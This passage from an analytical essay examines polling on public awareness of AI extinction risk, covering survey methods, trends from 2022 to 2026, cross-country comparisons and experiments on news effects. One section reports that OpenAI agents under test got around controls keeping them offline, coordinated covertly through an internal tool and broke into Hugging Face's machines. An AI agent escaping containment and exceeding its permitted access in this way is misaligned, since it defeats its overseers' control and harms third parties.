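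Weighting would make the samples more representative but the estimates less precise. Gallup (2026), the American polling company, includes design effects in all its reported margins of error. A design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of a result. The variance increases because one answer counted three times gives less information than three separate answers. If the Observatory weighted its results and the design effect were 1.5, every standard error here would grow by 22%. The last two rises would still pass the usual significance test, at 2.3 and 2.2 standard errors, but they would fail if the design effect were much above 1.9.

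Finally, the Observatory runs its waves at irregular times of its own choosing. The April 2023 wave came a few weeks after a famous open letter about AI, and the August 2026 wave came at most four weeks after a dramatic incident was disclosed. Nothing suggests that the Observatory chose those dates to get high figures. But running waves more often when AI is in the news will mix short-lived peaks with lasting change, and a fixed schedule would avoid this.

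### The waves and the news

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the first wave followed within weeks, so the series has no reading from before ChatGPT. The 7% may already include people who thought of AI because of the chatbot.

News coverage of AI grew about sixfold after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), an analysis of articles from a range of publications, found an average of 132 a month before the release and 842 after it. Google searches followed the same pattern. At most of the outlets, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT, so much of the increase was probably about a popular new product. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies of AI coverage. Most of the studies found a strong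 increase in volume, but also "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The growth in AI coverage therefore does not mean that coverage of extinction risk grew by a similar amount.

Mainstream outlets did cover extinction towards the end of the first interval. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The news items that the Observatory tested in April included a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI experiments should pause, and a Time article arguing that the only way to deal with the threat was to shut AI down. The Observatory suggests that the surge in coverage around ChatGPT caused the rise to 12.3%, but the timing is equally consistent with the letter having caused it.

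Awareness rose least over the next year, and this is the only rise in the series that is clearly within the range expected by chance. That does not fit well with the idea that coverage drives awareness, because AI extinction risk was prominent in the media during this period. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning about extinction. In June, Time put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the media of those months as flooded with doomsday scenarios. The warning also reached politicians, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, mention a speech to the European Parliament that echoed it.

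Awareness may have jumped in June 2023 and mostly faded by April 2024, but nobody can check because there was no survey wave in between. Barten cites earlier research in which about half of the measured effect of such messages persisted. It's also possible that people who follow AI news had already heard the argument by April 2023, and that the new coverage mostly reached them again.

The third interval lasted 20 months. Its best-known event is the publication in September 2025 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who have warned about extinction for years. The December 2025 wave came three months later, and Barten didn't suggest a cause for the rise in the post about it. Nine percentage points of American adults is roughly 24 million people. Hardly any book sells a tenth as many copies, so for the book to have caused the rise,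 it must also have reached people through interviews, reviews and conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes surveys completed by 89 people at a Harvard event about the book in March 2026, but events of that size are too small to change a national figure.

There is little data on media coverage for this period. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports of harm from AI into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall even as the number of articles about it rises, so the analysis can't replace a monthly count of articles about extinction, which would be the most useful series to compare with the Observatory's.

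### The summer of 2026

For the last interval, the Observatory points to two causes: faster progress in AI capabilities, and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" and the accompanying media attention. The main event of that summer was a break-out at OpenAI. The company was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards, running them as agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet, used an internal software tool as a message board to coordinate with each other, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its machines between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

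The Hugging Face break-out would plausibly make people think of AI when asked about extinction, because it is a concrete case of AI escaping human control, which had previously been a prediction or a film plot. Campaigners quickly saw its value. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. The most effective narrative began with present harms such as lost jobs, moved on to the break-out, and ended with future catastrophe. Participants were shown these messages, so their reactions don't measure how many Americans had heard of the break-out by August.

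There are also reasons to doubt that the break-out explains most of the rise to 34%. At most four weeks of the eight-month interval came after the disclosure, and early coverage treated the incident largely as a story about hacking. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), published in Scientific American the day after the disclosure, said that the breach underscored concerns about the cybersecurity capabilities of new models. Readers could connect the incident to extinction themselves, especially given the word "rogue" in the title, but the article emphasized cybersecurity. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" on 26 August, after the Observatory had published its figure.

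Search data point the same way. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports, from Google Trends, that searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% in September 2026 compared with August. Even in August, the month after the break-out became public, people searched for that phrase less than a fiftieth as often as they did in September. Rises this steep usually start from very few searches, and one phrase is a narrow measure of public curiosity. Still, 34% of the Observatory's sample named AI in a month when hardly anyone was searching for this phrase. Either the idea was already so familiar that people didn't need to look it up, or survey answers and searches have little to do with each other.

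### September 2026, after the last wave

The biggest burst of publicity came too late to affect any of the five figures. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the sequence of events. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and the heads of rival companies endorsed it. Coxon's post had 164.8 million views by the middle of the month, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. That total includes people abroad, people who scrolled past and repeat views, so it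 doesn't measure how many Americans took in the message.

Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* collects reactions from that week. Parents at a school hockey game asked a congressman what was going on. A church worker in Miami told the pastor that the subject was now "everywhere in the press" and no longer "an isolated thing". Daniel Roher, who had released a documentary about AI risk in March and been disappointed by its impact, began getting calls from friends and family. By the end of the month, the sceptical L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) complained that nearly every news site and cable show was covering the story.

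Soares told the same Hindustan Times reporters that his message "never broke containment until now", meaning that it had never spread far beyond people already interested in it. He co-wrote the 2025 book and has no motive to play down its effect, so his remark is some evidence that the book had little to do with the rise the Observatory recorded three months after publication. But the remark is hard to reconcile with the Observatory's series. If a third of Americans already named AI in August, the idea had spread well beyond that group before Coxon resigned. Soares may have meant the detailed argument, while the Observatory was counting people who had picked up only the general idea. Or the panel may be more exposed to the subject than Americans as a whole, and 34% is too high.

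Awareness may now be far above 34%, but no survey wave shows it yet. SmarterArticles states that September "did move the numbers", apparently because 53% of Americans told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63% told another pollster in mid-September 2026 that there was at least a moderate risk. The pollsters asked different questions with different answer scales, so the ten-point gap could come entirely from the wording.

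### Why the timing can't identify the cause

There are three common explanations for the rise in awareness: people read and hear more about the risk, they use AI themselves and see what it can do, and AI systems have begun to do alarming things in reality. All three have grown since 2022 because AI has become more capable. Better models attract more users, can cause trouble in more ways, and get more coverage. Since the three have grown together, each would correlate with rising awareness whether or not it was a cause.

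The series also has only four intervals. Even with perfect monthly data on coverage, use and incidents, four changes are too few to estimate three separate effects plus any growth that would have happened without them. There might well have been some such growth, since people who have heard of the risk tell others about it. A straight line fits all five waves, as it would if no event had made any difference. That explanation is probably too simple, but the data can't rule it out.

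Personal use is the only explanation whose effect simple arithmetic can limit. According to Pew figures in Hindustan Times, about half of American adults had used a chatbot by early 2026, nearly 50% more than in 2024, so the share must have risen from about a third to a half. Even if nobody named AI until they had used a chatbot, awareness would have grown only in proportion to the number of users, from 15% to at most about 22%, provided users were as likely to name AI in 2026 as in 2024. The other 12 points would need another explanation. They could still come from use in a broader sense, because someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 may rely on a far more capable agent in 2026. The limit also assumes that use grew about as fast among Prolific participants as in the country as a whole.

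Coverage and incidents are even harder to separate, because the public learns about incidents through coverage. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, but public opinion could not have changed until the company disclosed this ten days later. The events of 2023 and 2026 suggest that coverage might have more effect when there is a real event to report. In 2023 there were warnings, but no AI system had done anything comparable to the break-out, and awareness barely rose in the following year. In 2026 the break-out came before the warnings, and the public response seems to have been much stronger. The L.A. Times column makes a similar connection, tracing the current scenario to AI systems that seemed to escape control and the full-blown panic to the warnings of Anthropic's current and former staff. But in 2026 AI was also far more capable and far more widely used, and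 the warnings were blunter and came from inside the companies, so comparing the two years can't show which difference mattered.

More frequent surveys would help a great deal. Gallup asks Americans every month an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and its July 2026 round ran from 1 to 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI's disclosure. If the Observatory had surveyed 300 people on those dates and another 300 in early August, it could have detected a jump of about seven points. Slow changes such as growing use of AI could not have caused much of that jump in so short a time. Asking respondents how often they use AI and whether they had heard of the break-out would also help somewhat, though people who already worry about AI probably follow news about it more closely. Experiments avoid that problem because they assign messages at random. They can show whether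 a given story makes people think of AI, but not how many Americans came across it.

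## Awareness in other countries

The Existential Risk Observatory has also asked its open question in the Netherlands and Britain. International surveys cover many more countries, but their questions are mostly about how likely extinction is, how people feel about AI, or whether they have heard of AI at all. The answers aren't directly comparable with the American 34%, though in some countries they set an upper limit on awareness.

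### The Netherlands

In December 2022, 11% of the Dutch participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's first experiment named AI, compared with 7% of the Americans. There were presumably 150 Dutch participants, so the 11% represents 16 or 17 people and has a margin of error of 5 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

The next Dutch figure is from 2024, when PauseAI lists a single figure of 19% for the Netherlands and the UK, without a sample size. Probably both countries came out at 19%, but the Observatory may have combined two samples, in which case the Dutch share could have been well above 19% and the British share closer to Elsey and Moss's 9%. If 19% is right for the Netherlands and the sample was 300 people, as in the United States, the rise since December 2022 is 2.3 standard errors, which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

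The Dutch were therefore four points ahead of the Americans in both 2022 and 2024. The average gap has a standard error of 2.1 points, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Dutch may have been somewhat more aware than Americans, and they are unlikely to have been much less aware.

The Observatory's own work could be one reason. In roughly its first two years, it placed about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers and held a sold-out debate, and parliament passed a motion on the subject. Dutch television also covered the risk. *Datapoint*, a forum post, describes a talk-show item of about two and a half minutes on a public channel in March 2023, in which a guest wondered why anyone would work on a technology with a 10% probability of ending humanity. But the item aired after the first Dutch survey, and ten newspaper articles have a limited audience.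 The survey panel may matter more, because Prolific is an English-language platform and its Dutch participants probably follow American and British news more closely than other Dutch people do.

### Britain

YouGov's list question goes back further than the Observatory's series. The share of Britons who chose AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by the spring of 2023. According to YouGov, AI was the only threat on the list to show an increase between the last two dates. Even if each wave had only 1,000 respondents, that ten-point rise would be about seven standard errors. Unlike the American series, the British one includes readings from before ChatGPT's release, which suggest that awareness was low and nearly flat from 2016 to early 2022.

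The same YouGov surveys also asked whether the government should make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. The share who said yes rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, support for such plans grew by 17 points, while the share choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction grew by only two. Some supporters may have had threats smaller than extinction in mind, but many must have come to see AI as a danger worth preparing for while still ranking nuclear war and climate change above it. A question that asks only for the top three causes misses that change. Although concern about AI rose in 2023, the share of Britons who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at around 10%.

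The threats people choose from the list can change within weeks. In January 2022, 43% chose nuclear war. When YouGov asked again after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% chose it, while the shares choosing other threats hardly changed. By the spring of 2023 the figure had fallen to 55%, reversing a third of the increase even though the war continued. The AI figure of 17% comes from a week when extinction was in the headlines, and some of the increase in that figure may also have faded.

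A later British result from this list is hard to find. The closest recent figure comes from a September 2026 poll by the research firm Opinium, which the radio station LBC reported in *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Almost one in four said they had stopped using AI, or were using it less, because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity. Anyone who changed their habits because of the warnings must have heard them, so this share is a minimum for self-reported awareness. The true figure is probably much higher, because plenty of people will have heard the warnings and carried on as before. Others had no AI use to cut, since 37% of British adults told YouGov in December 2025 that they never used it. Even the minimum is uncertain, though, because some people may have cut back for other reasons and blamed the warnings when the pollster mentioned them.

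Prompted questions give much higher figures, which vary widely. In the same December 2025 survey, 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. In an undated poll on PauseAI's page, about half of respondents were very or somewhat worried about extinction from AI, and respondents put the probability of extinction at 9%. A "threat to humanity" can mean much less than extinction, which may account for part of the difference.

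### The same list in America

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the answers of 1,128 American adults to the same list question in August 2025. Their answers closely resemble the British ones of 2023: 55% chose nuclear war in both countries, and 16% chose AI in America, against 17% in Britain. The most obvious difference is that 12% of the Americans chose a religious apocalypse, against 5% of the Britons in YouGov (2022). The similarity on AI doesn't prove that the two countries are equally aware, because the surveys are more than two years apart and awareness probably rose in both countries between them.

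The American list also provides a check on the Observatory's figures. Interpolating linearly between the Observatory's April 2024 and December 2025 waves gives 22% for August 2025, six points above YouGov's 16%. The gap arises because YouGov's respondents chose about two threats each, while the Observatory asks for three. As a share of all answers, AI received about 8% on the American list and would have received about 7% in the Observatory's question.

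In Britain, however, AI got between 8% and 9% of the choices on the list and only about 3% of the typed answers in Elsey and Moss's survey. If the format affected Americans as it seems to have affected Britons, a weighted American sample would have given AI about 3% of its typed answers in August 2025, and only 8% or 9% of people would have named AI, instead of 22%. This estimate is rough because timing may also explain part of the British gap. But like the dispute over the British figures for 2024, it suggests that the Observatory's procedure produces higher numbers than weighted surveys do.

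The list also offers some support for Elsey and Moss's guess about Reform voters. Among Americans, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, while 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats chose climate change. The gap on AI could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if people who don't worry about the climate are freer to choose something else on the list.

### Six countries in September 2026

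Five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the British research firm Public First began polling more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for the news outlet Politico. The firm asked how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity, which measures perceived likelihood rather than awareness.

Irtafax's Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives figures for the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none, and about half wanted to pause the development of more powerful systems.

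The total for France was 62%, and Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to see such a risk. The American total was almost the same, at 63%, adding up the figures in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). But 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 12% in France and an average of 11% in the five countries other than the United States. With samples this large, a five-point gap is far larger than chance would produce. Either more Americans are convinced that AI will destroy humanity, or Americans are more willing to choose the strongest answer on a scale.

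Public First also found that 49% of French respondents thought AI company employees who warn of extinction sincerely believe in the danger, while 25% thought the warnings were a marketing ploy to make the products look powerful. Among people aged 25 to 34, 34% thought they were marketing. Young French adults have generally heard much more about AI than their elders, so a low awareness figure among them could reflect suspicion of the warnings rather than ignorance.

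### How much people have heard about AI

People generally need to have heard of AI before they can name it as a cause of extinction. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, measured this awareness in 25 countries for the Pew Research Center. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults between January and April 2025, by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in most of the poorer ones. All samples were nationally representative. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little, and 14% nothing at all.

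The table shows twelve of the countries, ordered by the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Country | Heard a lot | Heard at least a little | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 95% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Australia | 44% | 97% | 49% | 38% | 13% |
| Brazil | 22% | 69% | 48% | 37% | 10% |
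| United Kingdom | 41% | 90% | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| France | 52% | 92% | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| Netherlands | 46% | 90% | 34% | 48% | 16% |
| Kenya | 12% | 48% | 31% | 43% | 17% |
| Germany | 51% | 96% | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 53% | 89% | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 61% | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| India | 14% | 46% | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 21% | 78% | 16% | 61% | 22% |

In early 2025, only 46% of Indians and 48% of Kenyans had heard of AI, so unprompted awareness of the extinction risk could hardly have been higher than that, and it was almost certainly far lower. In December 2025, 24% of the Observatory's American sample named AI, or about a quarter of the 95% of Americans who had heard of it. If the same share of Indians and Kenyans who had heard of AI had named it, awareness would have been about 12% in both countries. Even that is probably too high, because most of those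 who had heard of AI had heard only a little.

In rich countries, so many people have heard of AI that the share who have is not a useful measure. Pew found that nine in ten Britons had heard of it, and DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, puts the figure at 97% for 2025/2026.

Neither Pew's 25-country survey nor the 15-country poll that Public First published in June 2026 covered China, although Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models.

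### How people feel about AI

The June poll covered more than 18,000 people. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Job losses, loss of human control over advanced systems and misuse were among the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Those scenarios are the closest the poll comes to evidence of existential worry, but people can want to keep control of AI for many reasons besides survival, and Public First had already raised the subject.

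Ipsos, a French polling company, runs a yearly survey on AI in 32 countries. Ipsos (2026) found that attitudes had changed little since a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves, which it attributes to the arrival of ChatGPT. In America, unprompted awareness doubled between April 2023 and December 2025, according to the Observatory. The Ipsos finding combines many countries, so American attitudes may have changed more than the rest. Still, general attitudes to AI can apparently stay much the same while the idea of extinction spreads, so measuring them is a poor substitute for measuring awareness.

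Polls in single countries often have the same limitation. In a German poll on PauseAI's page, 14% expected AI to have a positive influence on the world and 40% a negative one, but the poll doesn't show how many of the pessimists were thinking of extinction. In Australia, the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that people's main concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. An Australian poll by Ready Research, also on PauseAI's page, found that 64% wanted the government to focus on catastrophic outcomes and 25% on job losses. Both results could be accurate, since people may worry regularly about their jobs but think about catastrophe only when a pollster asks what the government should focus on.

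### Why the figures are hard to compare

Two international surveys got very different results in Brazil. It was among the five most worried countries in Pew's survey, where only 10% of Brazilians were mainly excited. In Public First's poll a year later, Brazil's public was among the four most positive of the 15 surveyed. Brazilians may have changed their minds, but the questions also differed. Pew asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, and Public First asked whether AI would make society better or worse. A person can be uneasy about AI and still expect it to help the economy.

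The two firms may also have reached different Brazilians. Pew interviewed people there face to face. GZERO Media doesn't describe how Public First found its respondents in June, but the firm's September poll ran online. In a country where many people are rarely or never online, an internet survey misses many of the poor and rural, and those it reaches know more about AI. In every country Pew surveyed, people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI. In Poland, 68% of them had, compared with 26% of others.

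Suppose an online panel can reach 40% of a country's adults. If 20% of those adults would name AI as a cause of extinction, and 5% of everyone else would, the true national figure is 11%, but a poll of the panel would find 20%. Weighting by age and education would close only part of the gap. Online polls would therefore exaggerate awareness most in countries where panels reach the fewest adults, which are probably also the countries where awareness is lowest. This would make awareness look more uniform across countries than it is.

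Translation makes poll answers harder to compare, even between French and English. The second-highest answer in the September poll appears as a "significant risk" in The Blaze and as a "risque important" in Clubic. The French phrase clearly means a large risk, whereas some English speakers use "significant" for any risk that isn't negligible. If respondents saw these words, the French 23.5% and the American 20% don't measure quite the same belief. Translation also affects open questions, because coders in each language have to decide which words count, and the nearest Dutch or Japanese equivalents of "computers" and "technology" may be broader or narrower than the English words.

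National habits in answering survey scales are harder to detect. In South Korea, 61% told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited, the highest share in any country. The low South Korean figure for concern therefore mostly reflects people choosing the middle answer, since only 22% were mainly excited. Among people who took a side, 42% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, against 64% of Japanese and 83% of Americans. The three countries rank in the same order either way, so answering habits can't explain all of the difference, but the sizes of the gaps depend heavily on whether the middle answer is counted.

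India's figures have a different problem. The three answers add up to only 74%, so about a quarter of Indian respondents gave none of them. Many of these people had probably never heard of AI. Those who were mainly concerned made up 19% of all respondents, but 26% of those who gave one of the three answers.

A threat's ranking depends on the alternatives offered. About a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, while 6% of American voters in The Argument's poll put it among their top two issues. People are more likely to choose AI from a list of worries than when asked about voting. YouGov's list is the best for comparing Britain and America because it names the same eleven threats in both countries.

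Typed answers to open questions avoid most of the problems with scales and lists. A pollster could improve on nearly all the current data about national differences by asking random samples in, say, ten countries the same open question in the same week, coding the answers by one rule and publishing them. A sample of 1,000 per country would be large enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points between countries where about one person in ten names AI.

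### Possible reasons for national differences

Most of the proposed explanations come from data on general awareness or concern, so it matters which of these they actually explain.

People in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI in general. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between income per head and the share who had heard a lot was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. South Korea is an exception. It is about as rich as Japan, but only 21% of South Koreans said they had heard a lot, compared with 53% of Japanese people. Most of that gap comes from older people, since 6% of South Koreans over 50 had heard a lot, compared with 52% of those under 35. People in the two countries may also understand "a lot" differently.

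Income explains concern much less well. Public First found the most negative views in the United States and Canada and the most positive in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil, which fits the idea that people in rich countries have more office jobs to lose. But in Pew's survey, Brazilians are among the more worried, and South Koreans and Israelis are among the least. Calculated from Pew's figures for all 25 countries, the correlation between having heard a lot about AI and being mainly concerned about it is only about 0.36, which could be chance with so few countries.

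Language might matter because most of the prominent warnings about extinction come from Americans and first appear in English. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds that Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons are more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. But these countries have much else in common, including their wealth and much of their media. And in Pew's survey, Italians, Brazilians and Greeks were at least as concerned as Canadians and Britons, while people in Nigeria, Kenya and India, where English is an official language, were less concerned. The French were as likely as Americans to see at least a moderate risk of extinction.

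Concern about AI is more closely related to trust in government than to language. Poushter and colleagues asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% did, in Indonesia 74% and in Israel 72%. Between 19% and 32% of people in those countries were mainly concerned about AI. Only 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate it, and about half of the people in each country were mainly concerned. The pattern is similar for trust in the European Union. Germans and the Dutch trusted it most among the member countries surveyed, and they were less concerned about AI than the French, Greeks, Italians and Poles, who trusted it least. In September 2026, Germans were also less likely than the French to see a risk of extinction.

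Pew found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally trust their country more to regulate it. People who trust regulators may worry less about AI as a result, but people who like AI may also see less for regulators to get wrong.

Optimism about technology is also hard to isolate as an explanation for why people in some countries worry less about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several large surveys, finds that Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. If optimism and trust in government go together, country-level data can't separate their effects. Being optimistic about AI is also close to being unworried about it, so the first does little to explain the second.

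The Dutch are the best available test of whether concern and distrust predict unprompted awareness. In 2025 they were much less concerned about AI than Americans (34% against 50%), and they were among the Europeans who most trusted the EU to regulate it. If distrust and pessimism made people think of AI as a cause of extinction, the Dutch should have named it less often than Americans, but in the Observatory's samples they named it slightly more often. One country with two small samples can't refute a theory, but this result gives no support for using concern or distrust to guess at awareness elsewhere.

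The remaining explanation is media coverage, which is plausible but almost untested. The jump in British answers about nuclear war shows how fast news can change what people think is likely to end the world. In September 2026, warnings from a few people at American companies made news across the West within days, and the results from the six countries that Public First then polled were within ten points of each other. The results may have been similar because people in all six had followed the same story, or because they had agreed all along. Without a survey that asked the same question in August, we can't tell which.

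## What news items and arguments do to awareness

Several teams have shown people news items, written arguments or a talk about extinction from AI and measured what changed. Most found that awareness or concern rose afterwards, but by widely varying amounts.

### One article or one video

Across the ten groups in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, an average of 40% of participants either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list after one article or video. The figure was 26% for the weakest item and 64% for the strongest. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

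About 8% had named AI at the start, so between 40% and 48% must have named it at the end. That is more than the 34% recorded in August 2026, after nearly four years of news. But more than half the participants still left AI off their list immediately after reading or watching something about it. Some presumably found the material unconvincing, and others may have accepted it but still thought nuclear war and pandemics more likely.

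With only 50 people in a group, the margin of error around 40% is about 14 points. Among ten groups, one could come out at 26% by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 64%, which is about 3.5 standard errors above the average. That figure probably came from the group shown a CNN video, which was an outlier when the Observatory later compared all its items.

The April 2023 study added a question about concern. One of the items was a Time article by the Observatory's own Otto Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

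| Item | Named AI for the first time or moved it up | Rise in average likelihood, in points | Rise in average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Trusted the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | 8 | 1.5 | over 80% |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 | over 80% |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| Time (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | over 30% | 4 | 1.3 | over 80% |
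| Fox News, video | about 30% | 8 | 0.7 | 62% |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | 4 | 0.9 | 55% |

The three measures agree only loosely. The Fox News video raised likelihood estimates about as much as the Economist article did, but far fewer of its viewers than of the article's readers named AI. The median estimate among the video's viewers rose much less than the average, so very large increases by a few people may account for most of the rise. The Observatory suggests that these viewers trust Fox News.

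### What a control group would have shown

Both studies used a pre-post design, in which everyone answers the same questions before and after seeing an item. Nobody saw an unrelated item instead, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway.

Some participants would probably have named AI the second time even after an unrelated article, because the survey had already asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction. That question introduced the connection to anyone who had never made it. Participants could also guess what the researchers were hoping for. A person who has just read a warning about AI, and then gets the same question about extinction again, may feel that repeating the old answer is unhelpful. More than half still didn't name AI, so few people can have felt much pressure to please, but if even one participant in ten named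 AI for that reason, it would account for a quarter of the measured effect.

The Observatory's scoring rule, which treated downward moves the same as no change, is a smaller problem. It hardly affects the open question, because people who hadn't named AI couldn't move it down, but it matters a lot for the probability question. People often can't remember whether they wrote 10% or 15% a few minutes ago, so many answers will rise by accident and about as many will fall, but the rule counts only the rises. A reader of the first study recommended using the average change instead, in which accidental rises and falls cancel out. The rise of 6.8 points is such an average, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

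Asking people whether a text changed their minds gives even weaker evidence. In a small pilot by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers said that a three-minute explainer about superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The pilot did not measure their concern beforehand, so nobody can check whether it rose, and some readers may have reported a change out of politeness to the person who gave them the text.

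### Short written arguments

One test with a sham message gives some idea of how much people's answers move for no good reason. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) describes polls that Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. About 570 people took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. AI Impacts recruited them through Positly, an online platform, and required only that they be in America. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

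In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. Random changes would produce a gap that large between rises and falls about one time in 17. The average estimate rose about 1.3 points from 24%.

The eleventh argument was the sham. It was introduced, like the others, as a reason why advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Two of the genuine arguments were less effective than the sham at raising people's estimates, and participants rated the sham the third most compelling of the eleven. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the ranking is mostly noise, but the result is some evidence against the idea that a paragraph of good reasoning will change the public's mind.

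The rise of 6.8 points in the Observatory's first study is about five times as large. Several differences could explain this. A news report is longer than a paragraph, has people in it, and comes from an outlet readers may trust. The questions also differed, and the Observatory's participants started from a lower average. I think length and format are the most likely explanations, but no experiment has compared a news report with a bare argument using the same people and the same question.

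In an early round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. One argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic. A listed counterargument is that this applies to anything that empowers humans. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about one time in 80. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in a later round, estimates rose overall.

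The researchers compared successive rounds, not random halves of one sample, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the result. But if the result is right, experiments with one-sided messages overstate the effect of real coverage, because journalists writing about extinction usually quote a sceptic. One reader suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which would be worth testing because people may react more to the existence of an objection than to its content.

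### Do extinction stories crowd out other harms?

Critics of the extinction narrative argue that it diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in three experiments in the first half of 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3, all through Prolific. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

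Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing quality would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

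The table shows how the answers of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large. The probabilities are adjusted upwards because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some were bound to appear to be confirmed by chance.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
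|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
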